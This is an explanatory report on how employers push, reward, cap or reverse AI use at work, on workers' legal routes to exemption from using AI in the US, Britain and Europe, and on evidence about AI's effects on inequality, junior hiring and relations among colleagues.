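Managers may be able to get the benefits of AI use without setting a quota. Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford, Roshni Raveendhran of the University of Virginia and Tami Kim of Dartmouth College interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services firm, and spent nearly two years observing the law firm. Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* (October 2026) describes the results.

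Two divisions of a law firm had similar work, size, pay and promotion rules, and both received the same AI tool for drafting contracts. In one division, the manager told paralegals that it would help them draft faster. They used it only for tasks they already did, and some said they felt like a cog in a machine. In the other, the manager asked which tasks they found boring and what they had always wanted to do but never had time for. These paralegals started using the tool for legal research and asked to join strategy meetings with the lawyers.

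The second group used the tool 58% more and experimented with it 70% more. Besides describing the tool differently, its manager arranged training, weekly lunches to share tips, mentoring on harder tasks and time for practice. With only two divisions, the researchers could not tell how much each of these mattered, or whether this manager was simply better. Karunakaran thinks the promise has to come with such support, because otherwise employees dismiss it as talk.

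In the interviews, employees whose companies required them to use AI said their work had lost meaning, and one was hesitant to learn new skills that could be out of date within a month. Interviews can't show how common such feelings are, but they suggest that requiring AI use could also weaken some workers' skills by discouraging them from learning anything else.

### Employers change course

Duolingo, the language-learning company, reversed its policy most openly. In April 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced in a memo quoted by Willison (2025) that AI use would count in hiring and performance reviews. A year later he said the company had dropped AI use from reviews. Employees had asked whether he wanted them to use AI for its own sake, and he decided that how well they did their jobs mattered more. Munis reports that he told them he would not force them to use AI where it didn't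 help. The company had also faced a public backlash, with some customers saying they had deleted the app, so staff complaints may not have been the only reason for the change.

Amazon shut down its KiroRank leaderboard on May 29, 2026, according to the Miami Herald. Amazon officially said the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, but employees told 404 Media they suspected that cheating and cost were the real reasons. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, gave their suspicion some support when he told staff that the ranking had pushed up costs and asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Meta's unofficial leaderboard had disappeared in April, two days after the press reported on it.

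Cost has become a reason to restrict AI use as well as to stop rewarding it. The Star reports that Uber used up its annual Claude Code budget early and now limits each employee to $1,500 a month on certain coding tools. Walmart has capped use of an in-house agent. Matt Kropp of Boston Consulting Group, which helps companies introduce AI, told Bloomberg that there was definitely waste, but warned that limits could be counterproductive just as employees were learning to use the tools.

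Some employers require workers to use a set number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms, according to a November 2026 Washington Post article, "Why mandating AI use in the workplace can backfire", excerpted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). Karunakaran told the newspaper that people can use a lot of tokens without creating much value. His research suggests that mandates may raise productivity at first, but that employees later feel devalued and start to use AI mindlessly just to meet the requirement. He recommends letting workers experiment and share what works.

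Some employers have also begun to object to AI-written text. Besides the recruiting company that banned AI-written internal messages, Tangermann describes an anonymous chief executive who threatened to fire the next person to send unedited ChatGPT text. These two cases don't show that most employers have turned against AI. An employer can also restrict careless messages while requiring AI for other work, but its employees then have to work out which uses will count in their favour and which could get them fired.

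In October 2026, Accenture cut what it pays centrally for each employee's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to $29 a month (Stan, 2026, *Accenture caps staff Claude spending at $29 a month*). Some employees had been spending up to $1,000. Client projects now have to pay for any use beyond the allowance. Eight months before the cut, the company had told senior staff that regular use of its AI tools would count towards promotion. Employees can still log in every week on $29, but those whose projects won't pay for more may struggle to become the expert users the promotion rule was meant to encourage.

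## Can a worker refuse to use AI?

In most of the US, an employer can dismiss someone for refusing to use AI, as it can for refusing most other lawful instructions, unless a law or a contract protects the refusal. In 2026, two American employees became publicly known for getting exemptions, both by using a law against religious discrimination.

### Erin Maus and David Durman

In April 2026, Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina, asked her employer to excuse her from using AI, arguing that it conflicted with her religious beliefs for environmental and ethical reasons. The employer, a large tech and entertainment company, agreed in May, according to Gizmodo's *The Pope’s AI Warning Could Help Workers Seek Religious Exemptions*. Maus belongs to Unitarian Universalism, a liberal religious movement with no fixed creed. *Software Engineer Gets A Religious Exemption From Using AI At Work*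 (Martinez, 2026) adds that her minister and an employment lawyer helped with the request, although her church has no doctrine on AI.

Maus now writes and reviews her code by hand. She says she recently finished a task as quickly as a colleague who did the same task with AI, but a single task shows little about her overall speed.

David Durman edits grant applications and handles compliance at the University of Kentucky. He has been a Humanist for about 30 years and describes Humanism as a belief system without a god that centres on human wellbeing and responsibility for one's own choices. The university had not required him to use AI, but *As bosses push workers to use AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that colleagues and managers kept suggesting ways to use it, and that Durman wanted an exemption before the suggestions became a rule.

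In a statement quoted in Mehta (2026), *Atheist wins “religious exemption” to get out of using AI at work*, he objects to AI's effects on jobs, the environment and the arts. He also told Religion News Service that thinking through his work helps him develop as a moral person, according to Tom's Hardware's *Man granted first-of-its-kind religious exemption against mandatory AI use at work*. (The headline wrongly calls the use mandatory.) On that view, he would lose some of that development by handing the work over, even if the AI did it well. He does not object to autocorrect, because it doesn't take over his thinking.

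The university approved Durman's request on September 25, about a month after he made it. Under the terms described in *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?* (Mollman, 2026), he does not have to use AI himself to do his work, but he may still have to attend meetings that involve AI, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through websites that use it. The university may review the arrangement as the technology and his duties change.

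Nugent (2026) points out in *The right to not use AI at work* that because both employers agreed, neither case sets a legal precedent. Durman may even have got more than a court would have ordered, because US law protects workers whose beliefs conflict with a job requirement, and his job did not yet require him to use AI.

### What counts as a religious belief in the US

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employers with at least 15 employees. If a worker's sincere religious belief conflicts with a job requirement, the employer must make a reasonable accommodation, meaning a change that removes the conflict, unless this would cause "undue hardship" to the business.

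The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law, defines religion broadly. The definition in its manual includes moral beliefs that involve no god, if the person holds them as strongly as others hold traditional religious views. It excludes personal preferences and purely social, political or economic philosophies. In one of the manual's examples, an employee refuses to cover a tattoo of her favourite band and says the band is practically her religion. This doesn't count as a religious belief because her feelings, however strong, aren't part of a wider set of beliefs about life, death, or right and wrong.

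A worker who thinks AI is inaccurate, or dislikes learning it, would therefore have no claim. The many non-users who told Gallup they had ethical objections would have to show that these belong to a broader moral or religious outlook. Also having political reasons would not defeat the claim. Venable's *Fired Because of Faith* (2025), a law firm's account of a case against the Chicago Transit Authority, describes a worker who opposed vaccines on religious grounds but also distrusted medical institutions. His employer argued that this distrust showed his religious reasons were insincere, and lost at trial.

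The worker's church does not have to agree either, because the law looks at what the individual believes. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV warned in an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, that AI could dehumanise people, but he did not tell Catholics to avoid it. Michael Naughton, who directs a centre for Catholic studies, told Business Insider that reading the encyclical as a right to refuse AI at work was "probably going down the wrong alley". He may be right about Catholic teaching, but the law firm Stinson warns employers not to reject a request on the ground that the encyclical doesn't support it. Corporate Compliance Insights cites a case against the Mayo Clinic's ambulance service, in which a federal appeals court let a worker's objection to a vaccine go forward although many other Christians had accepted the vaccine.

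Employers can still question a worker's sincerity if they have an objective reason. In *Flashpoints In Focus*, Solowey, Steinberg and Evans (2026), lawyers who advise employers, give the example of an employee who first complains that AI is hard to learn and cites religion only after hearing that using AI is compulsory. They also suggest asking the employee about a request written with AI.

The closest court case concerned a hand scanner that a coal company used to record attendance. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026), an evangelical Christian worker believed that scanning would leave him with the "mark of the beast" from the Book of Revelation, and said he was forced to quit because the company would not excuse him. In 2015 a jury awarded him more than half a million dollars, and an appeals court upheld the verdict,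 according to the National Law Review. The company had let two miners with injured hands type in a number instead, so it would have struggled to argue that an alternative was too difficult.

### When an exemption costs too much

For decades, many lower courts let employers refuse a religious accommodation that cost more than a trivial amount. The US Supreme Court rejected that test in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023). Gerald Groff, a mail carrier and evangelical Christian, resigned after the Postal Service disciplined him for refusing to deliver Amazon parcels on Sundays. The Court ruled unanimously that an employer refusing an accommodation must show "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business", taking its size and operating costs into account. It left the lower courts to decide whether accommodating Groff met that standard.

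Under the ruling, colleagues' resentment of an exemption is not a hardship, and extra work for them counts as one only if it in turn affects the business. The employer must also consider alternatives before refusing an exemption.

An exemption from AI is a greater burden when AI affects more of the job. Solowey and colleagues think it might be unreasonable to let a paralegal summarise company filings by hand if this took four times as long. Suppose a summary takes her one hour with AI and four without. If she writes two a month, refusing AI adds six hours, about 4% of a 160-hour month. If she writes 20, it adds 60 hours, more than a third of the month. Accommodating the same objection could be easy in the first job and an undue hardship in the second. Bloomberg Government quotes a legal scholar who expects engineers to be harder to accommodate than people who use AI only occasionally.

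Solowey and colleagues advise employers to measure the lost efficiency, but the choice of measure could decide the case. Demirer's team found that AI raised developers' code changes far more than their releases, so an employer that counted code changes would attribute a much larger efficiency loss to someone like Maus than one that counted releases.

An employer's case is also weaker if other staff ignore the tool without consequences. At the Chinese medical-device company with the query quota, many staff had still not tried the assistant after three months. A US employer in that position would struggle to explain why excusing one more worker from using the tool would be a hardship.

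### Philosophical belief in Britain

In Britain, section 10 of the Equality Act 2010 protects "any religious or philosophical belief". Tribunals decide which beliefs qualify using five conditions from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009). In that case, an employee said he had lost his job because of his beliefs about climate change, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled that such beliefs could qualify. An objection to AI would probably meet some of the conditions more easily than others.

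| The belief must | How an objection to AI might fare |
|---|---|
| Be genuine | Easier for someone who, like Durman, also switches off AI features when searching the web |
| Be more than an opinion about the facts as they now stand | "Chatbots make too many mistakes" would probably fail, but "people should do their own moral reasoning" might pass |
| Concern a weighty part of human life | Work, creativity and responsibility probably qualify |
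| Be cogent, serious and coherent | Harder for someone who uses AI at home and cannot explain the difference |
| Deserve respect in a democratic society and not conflict with others' basic rights | Unlikely to be a problem |

A tribunal rejected vegetarianism as a protected belief in 2019, partly because vegetarians have so many different reasons for not eating meat. In 2020 another accepted ethical veganism, in the case of a man whose belief shaped most of his daily life. Like vegetarians, people who avoid AI have very different reasons, so a claim based on a developed belief would have a better chance than one based on avoidance alone.

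A case about authorship suggests that people who object to AI because they want to own their work may struggle to win a legal claim. An employee of the fashion company Mulberry refused to sign a copyright agreement, citing her belief in a person's moral right to own her creative work. The Court of Appeal dismissed her claim in 2019, finding that she had refused because the wording didn't protect her own interests well enough, not because of her belief.

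Even if a worker's belief is protected, British law gives them weaker rights than Title VII gives Americans, because British employers have no general duty to accommodate beliefs. The worker would usually have to argue indirect discrimination by showing that a rule puts people who share the belief at a particular disadvantage. The employer can then defend the rule as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. It could probably justify requiring everyone to use one shared system more easily than requiring AI for every letter.

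### Age, disability and professional duties

A usage mandate could also disadvantage older staff. US law protects workers aged 40 and over from rules that hurt them disproportionately, but an employer can defend a rule based on a reasonable factor other than age. The evidence of a disadvantage is thin, because age makes only a small difference to how often people use AI. Older workers at a particular firm might have a stronger case if they missed its AI targets much more often than younger colleagues, or if the firm trained only younger staff.

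Disability law gives some workers a clearer way to refuse AI. Employers must make reasonable accommodations for disabled staff in the US and reasonable adjustments for them in Britain. A blind employee whose screen-reading software does not work with the company's chatbot could ask for another way to do the task. The same laws could help someone who needs AI when the employer bans it, such as a dyslexic administrator who relies on it to check her letters. Solowey and colleagues add that an employer that excuses one person because of a disability will find it hard to refuse the same exemption to someone who asks for it on religious grounds.

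Rights over using AI differ from rights over being assessed by it. California, for example, requires employers in some circumstances to let staff opt out of automated tools that help make decisions such as hiring or promotion. An employee who opts out could still have to write reports with a chatbot.

Professional rules protect only some refusals to use AI. In July 2024 the American Bar Association said in an opinion that lawyers must understand the limits of generative AI, check its output and protect clients' confidential information. A junior lawyer can therefore refuse to paste a client's secrets into an insecure chatbot, because under the association's model rules a superior's order does not excuse a clear breach. But she could not rely on the opinion to refuse AI altogether, and the association thought lawyers might eventually need such tools to do some tasks competently.

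### Union contracts and works councils

The clearest right to refuse comes from a union contract. The agreement that ended the Hollywood writers' strike in 2023, which ran until May 2026, barred studios from requiring writers to use AI software such as ChatGPT. Writers could choose to use it if the studio agreed. They could also refuse without giving a religious or philosophical reason or proving that their objection was sincere.

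Other contracts regulate how employers introduce AI. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the news organisation Politico had broken its agreement with its journalists' union by launching AI features without the required notice and human oversight. A contract like this gives the union a say, but it doesn't let an individual journalist refuse a tool that the employer has introduced as the contract requires.

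American workers without a union have some protection when they complain about AI together, because labour law covers joint action over working conditions. The law generally doesn't protect staff who stay at work but refuse part of their job, so a team is safer petitioning against an AI quota than agreeing to ignore it.

Union contracts can also limit religious exemptions. According to the EEOC, an accommodation is an undue hardship if it takes away something that a contract or seniority system guarantees to a colleague. For example, if a contract assigns AI-free tasks to workers in a fixed rotation, an employer would not have to break the rotation to give all of those tasks to one objector.

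In Germany, elected works councils have a say over technology that can monitor staff. In January 2024 a Hamburg court refused to let a works council stop an employer from allowing staff to use ChatGPT voluntarily through their own accounts, which the employer could not see. An employer that counted each person's prompts would probably have to negotiate with its works council first. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, France, ordered a company to suspend new AI tools until it had finished consulting its works council. Works councils in both countries can delay a mandate to use AI or negotiate one that leaves room for refusal, but they do not give individual workers a right to refuse.

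### The arguments for and against refusing

Durman objects to AI partly because of the harm he thinks it does, and partly because he wants to do his own thinking. His exemption does little about the harm, since his colleagues can go on using AI. Court Beyer of the American Humanist Association, which helped Durman with his request, compared the case to conscientious objection in wartime. Objectors don't usually expect their refusal to end the war, only to keep them from taking part. But an employee, unlike a conscript, can resign, even if leaving would hurt him badly. Many countries have also required objectors to do other service, so it might be fair for workers who refuse AI to take on more of the tasks that don't need it.

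Durman wants to think for himself. Nugent objects that he could read what an AI wrote and apply his own judgement to it, and that by refusing he denies himself useful information. This is a good objection when the facts are easy to check, but a weaker one when a person needs to understand the work well enough to answer for it. Programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who left the coding to AI learned less about how the code worked. A worker who will have to defend a contract in a negotiation has a practical reason as well as a moral one to draft it without AI, though neither reason applies much to a task like reformatting a spreadsheet.

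Employers can reply that they pay for the work and may decide how employees do it. An accountant cannot normally insist on paper ledgers, and someone who joins a company should expect its methods to change. This argument is convincing when the employer needs a particular result or a common system. When the employer only wants workers to enter a certain number of prompts, it is hard to see how refusing harms the business.

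A worker's refusal to use AI also affects colleagues. If a contract administrator refuses AI and takes longer over each letter, a colleague may be given more of the urgent ones. She would be doing extra work because of his objection without having agreed to it, which matters ethically even where it has no legal weight. But refusing may also save colleagues work. Many code reviewers in the survey by Newman's team said that programmers were now less able to explain their own changes, a problem that someone who writes all his own code is less likely to cause.

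Nugent also imagines two Humanists in one office. One believes that using AI is immoral because it undermines human autonomy, and the other that not using it is immoral where it makes people more productive. An employer could accommodate both if they had separate work. If they had to write a report together, the employer would have to choose between them or split up the report.

### Assignments and promotion after an exemption

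An exemption from using AI can protect a worker's job without protecting their career. The terms the University of Kentucky has described cover how Durman does his work, but not which projects he gets or how managers will judge him for promotion.

Title VII applies to assignments and promotions, and it forbids employers to retaliate against workers who complain of discrimination. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that a worker challenging a discriminatory transfer has to show only some harm, not serious harm. A company like Accenture, which told senior staff that only regular users of its AI tools could become leaders, might therefore have to make an exception for a religious objector. In a comparable example from the EEOC's manual, a Sikh employee seeks promotion to run a division where staff must trim their beards. His employer meets its duty to accommodate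 him by offering to let him wear two face masks instead.

An informal decision is harder for a religious objector to challenge than a promotion rule. Suppose a manager gives a new AI project to a colleague who knows the tools, and a year later promotes the colleague because the project went well. The manager may have had no bias against the objector's religion, and may have sincerely thought that the project would conflict with his beliefs. The objector would have lost the promotion partly because of his exemption from using AI, but he might not be able to prove discrimination.

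The exemption may not last either. Solowey and colleagues advise employers to put in writing that they can revisit it, because an accommodation that is reasonable now could be an undue hardship in six months. If the job comes to depend on AI, the employer should first look for another post with the same pay and prospects. The EEOC gives the example of an electrical lineman who must be available for emergencies at any time but cannot work on his Sabbath. If no equivalent post is available, his employer can meet its duty by offering him one that pays less.

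## What does uneven use do to inequality, entry-level work and relations among colleagues?

Missing one project or promotion may do a worker little harm in any given year, but the losses can add up. Suppose 100 AI users and 100 non-users join a firm in the same grade. At each of three promotion rounds, the firm promotes 50% of the remaining users and 40% of the remaining non-users. About 13 users and 6 non-users reach the top, so users hold about two-thirds of the senior posts. People in those posts decide which tools the firm buys and what counts as good work. If they make AI use a condition of promotion, the gap in promotion rates will widen.

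The example assumes that using AI helps people get promoted, which nobody has shown. There is better evidence for other steps in the process.

### How an early lead could grow

People in higher-income households use AI more, and those who use it are more likely to report a benefit than users in lower-income households. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) describes US Census Bureau data in which 77% of adults in households with an income of at least $150,000 had used AI in the past two months, compared with 42% in households below $25,000. Among people who had used AI, 53% of the richer group and 30% of the poorer group said it made them more productive.

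Multiplying these figures gives about 41 of every 100 richer adults who use AI and feel more productive, compared with 13 of every 100 poorer adults. The richer group was less than twice as likely to use AI but about three times as likely to report feeling more productive with it. The calculation is rough because the two questions covered slightly different groups of users, and the survey included people without jobs.

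Low-paid workers who use AI may gain as much from it as high-paid workers. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a survey of users of the company's Claude model, people in the highest-paid and lowest-paid occupations reported the largest productivity gains. The survey leaves out low-paid workers who tried AI and gave up, but it suggests that much of the inequality comes from differences in who uses AI at all.

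Practice may also widen the gap. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have successful conversations, as judged by Claude itself. The lead was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task. The researchers think people may learn by doing, but those who got little out of Claude had probably stopped using it before six months were up. Even if practice explains the whole difference, a late starter might close a lead of 3 to 5 points.

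It is much less certain that users turn the time they save into better assignments or promotions. Danish chatbot users had seen no measurable rise in pay by the end of 2024, and heavy AI users at Cisco may have been heading for promotion anyway. Visible AI use can also count against a worker. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites research by the software company Atlassian in which employees were less willing to recommend a colleague for a project if that colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the work was equally good.

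Nobody has tested whether heavy AI users write rules that favour people like themselves. Leaders use AI more than their staff, and some firms have tied promotion to AI use, but executives could adopt such rules for other reasons, such as impressing investors or selling AI services. Researchers could test whether firms whose leaders took up AI early tied promotion to AI use sooner than similar firms.

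AI could also reduce some kinds of inequality. Bailey cites an Anthropic analysis in which workers in the occupations most exposed to AI earned 47% more on average than those in the least exposed. If AI made the most exposed work cheaper, the pay gap between occupations could narrow even while the gap between colleagues in the same office grew. From August 2025 to February 2026, use of Claude became less concentrated among US states but more concentrated among countries. The five states with the heaviest use per person fell from 30% to 24% of all per-person use, while the 20 heaviest-using countries rose from 45% to 48%.

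### The double bind for women and older workers

Most surveys find that women use AI less than men, so they may miss any advantage it brings. Colleagues may also judge women who use AI more harshly than men who do. In the experiment by Acar's team, using AI lowered ratings of competence by 9% overall, and by more when the supposed author of the code was a woman or an older worker.

The two problems could reinforce each other. A woman who expects colleagues to rate her lower for using AI has a reason to use it less or hide that she uses it, and she would then appear less interested in it in a survey. She might also feel less sure of her ability. In the Census data that Bailey describes, 27% of men who used AI felt prepared to use it at work, compared with 17% of women, though this measures confidence, not skill. An employer that counts AI use in performance reviews would make her choice harder,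 because she would have to risk her colleagues' disapproval to do well on that measure.

The evidence for this bind is uneven. The gender gap in AI use seems to be shrinking. The finding that women face a larger penalty comes from one study of engineers, so the bind may be worst in fields that men dominate.

For older workers, the difference in use is small, so the penalty would be the larger part of the problem. In hiring, age has recently been an advantage. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has held up well for experienced workers, while people trying to enter those occupations have lost ground.

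### Fewer junior jobs at firms that adopt AI

Fewer junior posts would hurt young applicants whether or not they use AI, because being good with AI doesn't help when there is no job to apply for.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tested whether firms that adopt AI employ fewer juniors. The May 2026 version of their paper uses LinkedIn profiles and job adverts to follow 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These were less than 4% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

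Until the end of 2022, junior employment at these firms followed the same path as at other firms. It then dropped, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the others. Senior employment did not diverge in this way.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside each firm. The table uses invented figures to show how this works.

| Change in staff numbers | Juniors | Seniors | Juniors compared with seniors |
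|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that adopts AI | −4% | +5% | 9 points worse |
| Firm that does not | +3% | +3% | No difference |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two gaps, 9 points. A firm that lost a big client would probably cut juniors and seniors alike, so comparing the two groups removes much of the effect of a bad year. It does not remove the effect of a shock that hits only juniors at adopting firms. The actual estimate from this method was again about 9%.

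Firms that adopted AI mostly hired fewer juniors and did not lay more off. Relative to other firms, their juniors left less often than before, and juniors' chances of promotion rose slightly. Tasks that AI can do became less common in these firms' adverts for junior jobs but not for senior ones, and juniors did not get harder tasks in their place. Employment fell most among graduates of mid-ranking universities and less among those from the most and least prestigious ones.

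Junior employment started to fall in early 2023, only months after ChatGPT came out, when firms could not have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. If those expectations were too high, the fall could be temporary. Firms that recruit AI specialists may also differ from others in ways the researchers could not observe, although junior employment had followed similar trends in both groups for years before that.

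The method also misses firms where staff use AI without any formal project. That probably makes the estimate too low, because some firms in the comparison group use AI too.

Even so, these firms are too few to explain a large national decline. If they employ about 16% of juniors and cut junior posts by 9%, the loss is about 1.4% of all junior jobs in the data (0.16 × 0.09). For AI to have had a much larger effect, it would also have to have reduced junior jobs at firms that never advertised for an integrator.

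### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found a larger gap in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, but they did not know which firms used AI. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, then followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month in records from the payroll company ADP.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and overall employment in the sample rose.

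As in the study of adopting firms, the change came from hiring, not job losses. Employment of young people fell most in occupations where people mainly use Claude to do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where they mainly use it to help them work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused. Adjusting for other differences between occupations weakens the result considerably.

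| What the researchers adjusted for | Young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points lower |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9 points lower |
| Share of graduates, interest rates and remote work | 8 points lower |

The last figure could be due to chance. Graduate jobs may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the unadjusted figure exaggerates AI's effect. But AI is best at the kind of knowledge formal education teaches, so adjusting for education could remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the recent gap is wider in ADP's data than in national surveys.

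In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) scored from 0 to 100 how much of each occupation's work AI could do, before chatbots and again at the stage of AI agents. They compared the changes in score with employment data from a nationwide US government survey. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of workers under 30 in an occupation fell by about 8% for every 12 points its score had risen. Total employment in the exposed occupations did not fall.

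Most of the decline was in office and customer service work, among young people without a degree. Software and other technical jobs contributed little, despite the attention they get. Graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the exposed occupations. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in these occupations, which again suggests that fewer entered them. When the researchers compared occupations with similar levels of remote work, the decline shrank by up to half.

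These figures describe occupations, and none of the three studies compares young people who use AI with those who don't. People without degrees also use AI less at work, but the studies cannot show that this hurt them or that learning to use AI would have got anyone hired.

Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study gives a reason to doubt that AI is the cause of the decline in early-career jobs. It found that the workplaces encouraging chatbots were not driving the decline. Dominski and colleagues cite several other Nordic studies that found little effect on young workers.

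The American and Danish results could both be right. Letting staff use ChatGPT is a smaller step than recruiting someone to rebuild the firm's work around AI, and a firm that takes the larger step may already plan to employ fewer juniors. The Danish records also end in 2024, before AI agents spread. Fewer young Americans are probably entering occupations exposed to AI, but it is still unsettled how much of the decline AI has caused.

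### Where the next experts will come from

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures can teach, more easily than tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and mentoring. Senior staff have more tacit knowledge, but many gained it by doing simple work. For example, a trainee who checks the dates in 200 contracts, a task a computer could do, also learns how contracts go wrong.

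A 9% fall in junior hiring would not necessarily create a shortage of experts. Suppose a firm hires 100 juniors a year and eventually promotes 20 of them. If it hires 91, it can still fill those 20 posts by promoting 22%. If it hires only 50, it has to promote 40%, including many people it would otherwise have passed over.

The juniors who remain may also be less ready for promotion if AI does the simple tasks and nobody gives them harder ones. The job adverts in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study are weak evidence of this, because they list what firms ask for and not what juniors learn on the job.

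A firm that hires fewer juniors saves on salaries this year, but it may not notice a shortage of experts for ten years, because juniors can take that long to become experts. It can try to recruit experts trained by other firms, but this stops working if most firms also hire fewer juniors.

People who cannot find a first job are harmed sooner. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite research showing that early earnings strongly influence lifetime income, so even a temporary drop in hiring could hurt those looking for work at the time.

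### Asking a chatbot instead of a colleague

Juniors learn much of what they need to know by asking colleagues questions. At Anthropic, some of those questions now go to Claude. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. One employee sent 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude, and many said they now went to it first for help. About half said their teamwork had not changed.

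One senior engineer was sad that junior staff asked fewer questions, though he or she thought they got better answers and learned faster. But the junior staff also had less contact with someone who could notice a gap in their knowledge, recommend them for a project or warn them about a difficult client. Another employee disliked hearing "have you asked Claude?" in reply to a question. Where that reply is normal, someone who avoids AI may lose their usual source of help.

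These employees work for a company that sells the tool, their answers were not anonymous, and the most enthusiastic may have been the quickest to volunteer. Weaker evidence from elsewhere also suggests that mentoring has declined. BCG's *Rebuilding the Engineering Growth Ladder for an AI-First World* describes a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers, in which 38% of engineering leaders agreed that AI tools had reduced the direct mentoring juniors get. The survey recorded leaders' impressions, not the number of meetings or questions.

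In an experiment with 248 office workers, Chow and colleagues tested how using AI affects asking colleagues for help. Participants read scenarios in which they had worked on a task with or without AI, then answered questions about whether they would seek a particular colleague's help. On a scale from 1 to 5, their wish for help was 0.24 points lower on average in the scenarios with AI. The size of the drop depended on the task.

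| Task | Drop in the wish for a colleague's help |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 0.41 |
| Improving a piece of work | 0.26 |
| Getting reassurance about a judgement | 0.17 |
| Looking up information | 0.12 |

The last two differences could be due to chance. People may still want a colleague's reassurance because the colleague knows the project, and they may never have wanted to bother anyone with a simple search. It made no clear difference whether the AI had assisted with the task or done most of it.

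These drops are small, and participants only imagined what they would do. Still, brainstorming is one way a junior employee can impress a senior one, so losing it could matter more than the small average drop would imply. Chow and colleagues also found that relationships with coworkers seemed more vulnerable for non-managers than for managers.

Using AI does not always make people withdraw. Chow and colleagues cite a study in which frequent AI use was associated with loneliness, but also with a stronger need for company, which led people to help their colleagues more.

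### Keeping useful methods secret

AI users could make up for some of this lost contact by teaching colleagues what they have learned, but many have reasons not to. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 workers in law, software, marketing and other fields, conducted between December 2024 and January 2025. All used generative AI for work at least weekly, and none worked for an organisation that banned it.

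The workers learned a lot from one another. A software architect, for example, heard in a team meeting that Copilot could write tests for his code, which had not occurred to him. But many also removed signs of AI from their work, such as the word "delve" or excessive comments in code. Some did this because they feared disapproval. Others were improving a weak draft and took pride in a result nobody would recognise as AI's.

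Xia and colleagues describe a social media manager whose coworker asked him to fix a spreadsheet formula. He used AI but did not tell her. "She thought I was a genius," he said, and he thought it was putting him ahead.

He gains standing because she doesn't know he used AI to fix the formula. If he had explained, she could have fixed the next one herself, but now she will probably ask him again. Hiding AI use can therefore preserve the gap between users and non-users even when they get on well, and the user may benefit.

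Other workers kept quiet about using AI for different reasons, which call for different remedies. A trainee solicitor hid her AI use because she thought older colleagues looked down on it. A cybersecurity engineer said nothing because her employer's AI policy was still a draft, so a clear policy might be enough to change her mind. A data analyst would happily have explained her methods, but her colleagues only wanted the answer. Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common these motives are.

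### Resentment between colleagues

Research on resentment also covers AI users much better than non-users. One interviewee in the study by Xia's team, a bid writer, could tell when colleagues had pasted in a chatbot's answer, and teased them so that they would know she had noticed. She used AI herself, so her complaint was about careless work rather than the tool.

Seniors also distrust work that juniors do with AI. In a survey of 1,569 developers by the software company BairesDev, 85% of juniors said AI had improved their understanding of software development, but only 16% of seniors believed that juniors fully understood the AI-written code they submitted (Salivio, 2026, *AI tools widen gap in junior software engineers' skills*). Both groups could be right, since juniors may understand more than before without fully understanding the code. But seniors who doubt juniors' understanding may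 give them less responsibility, which the juniors may think is unfair.

Researchers have not measured how people who use AI and people who avoid it feel about each other when they do the same job on the same team. Other studies have found some likely causes of resentment, such as unequal shares of checking work and suspicion that a colleague did not earn her results. Surveying both groups about the same projects could show whether they blame each other or blame the employer for setting uneven rules.

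### What narrows the gap, and for whom?

Bailey cites research by Google, which sells AI tools, in which a single training session tripled daily AI use among women in Britain. Without a starting level, that could mean a rise from 4% to 12% or from 20% to 60%. The result covers only how often the women used AI, not whether they gained pay, promotions or better work.

Danish workers whose employers offered encouragement, training and a company chatbot together were the most likely to use chatbots, but even their earnings had not yet measurably risen.

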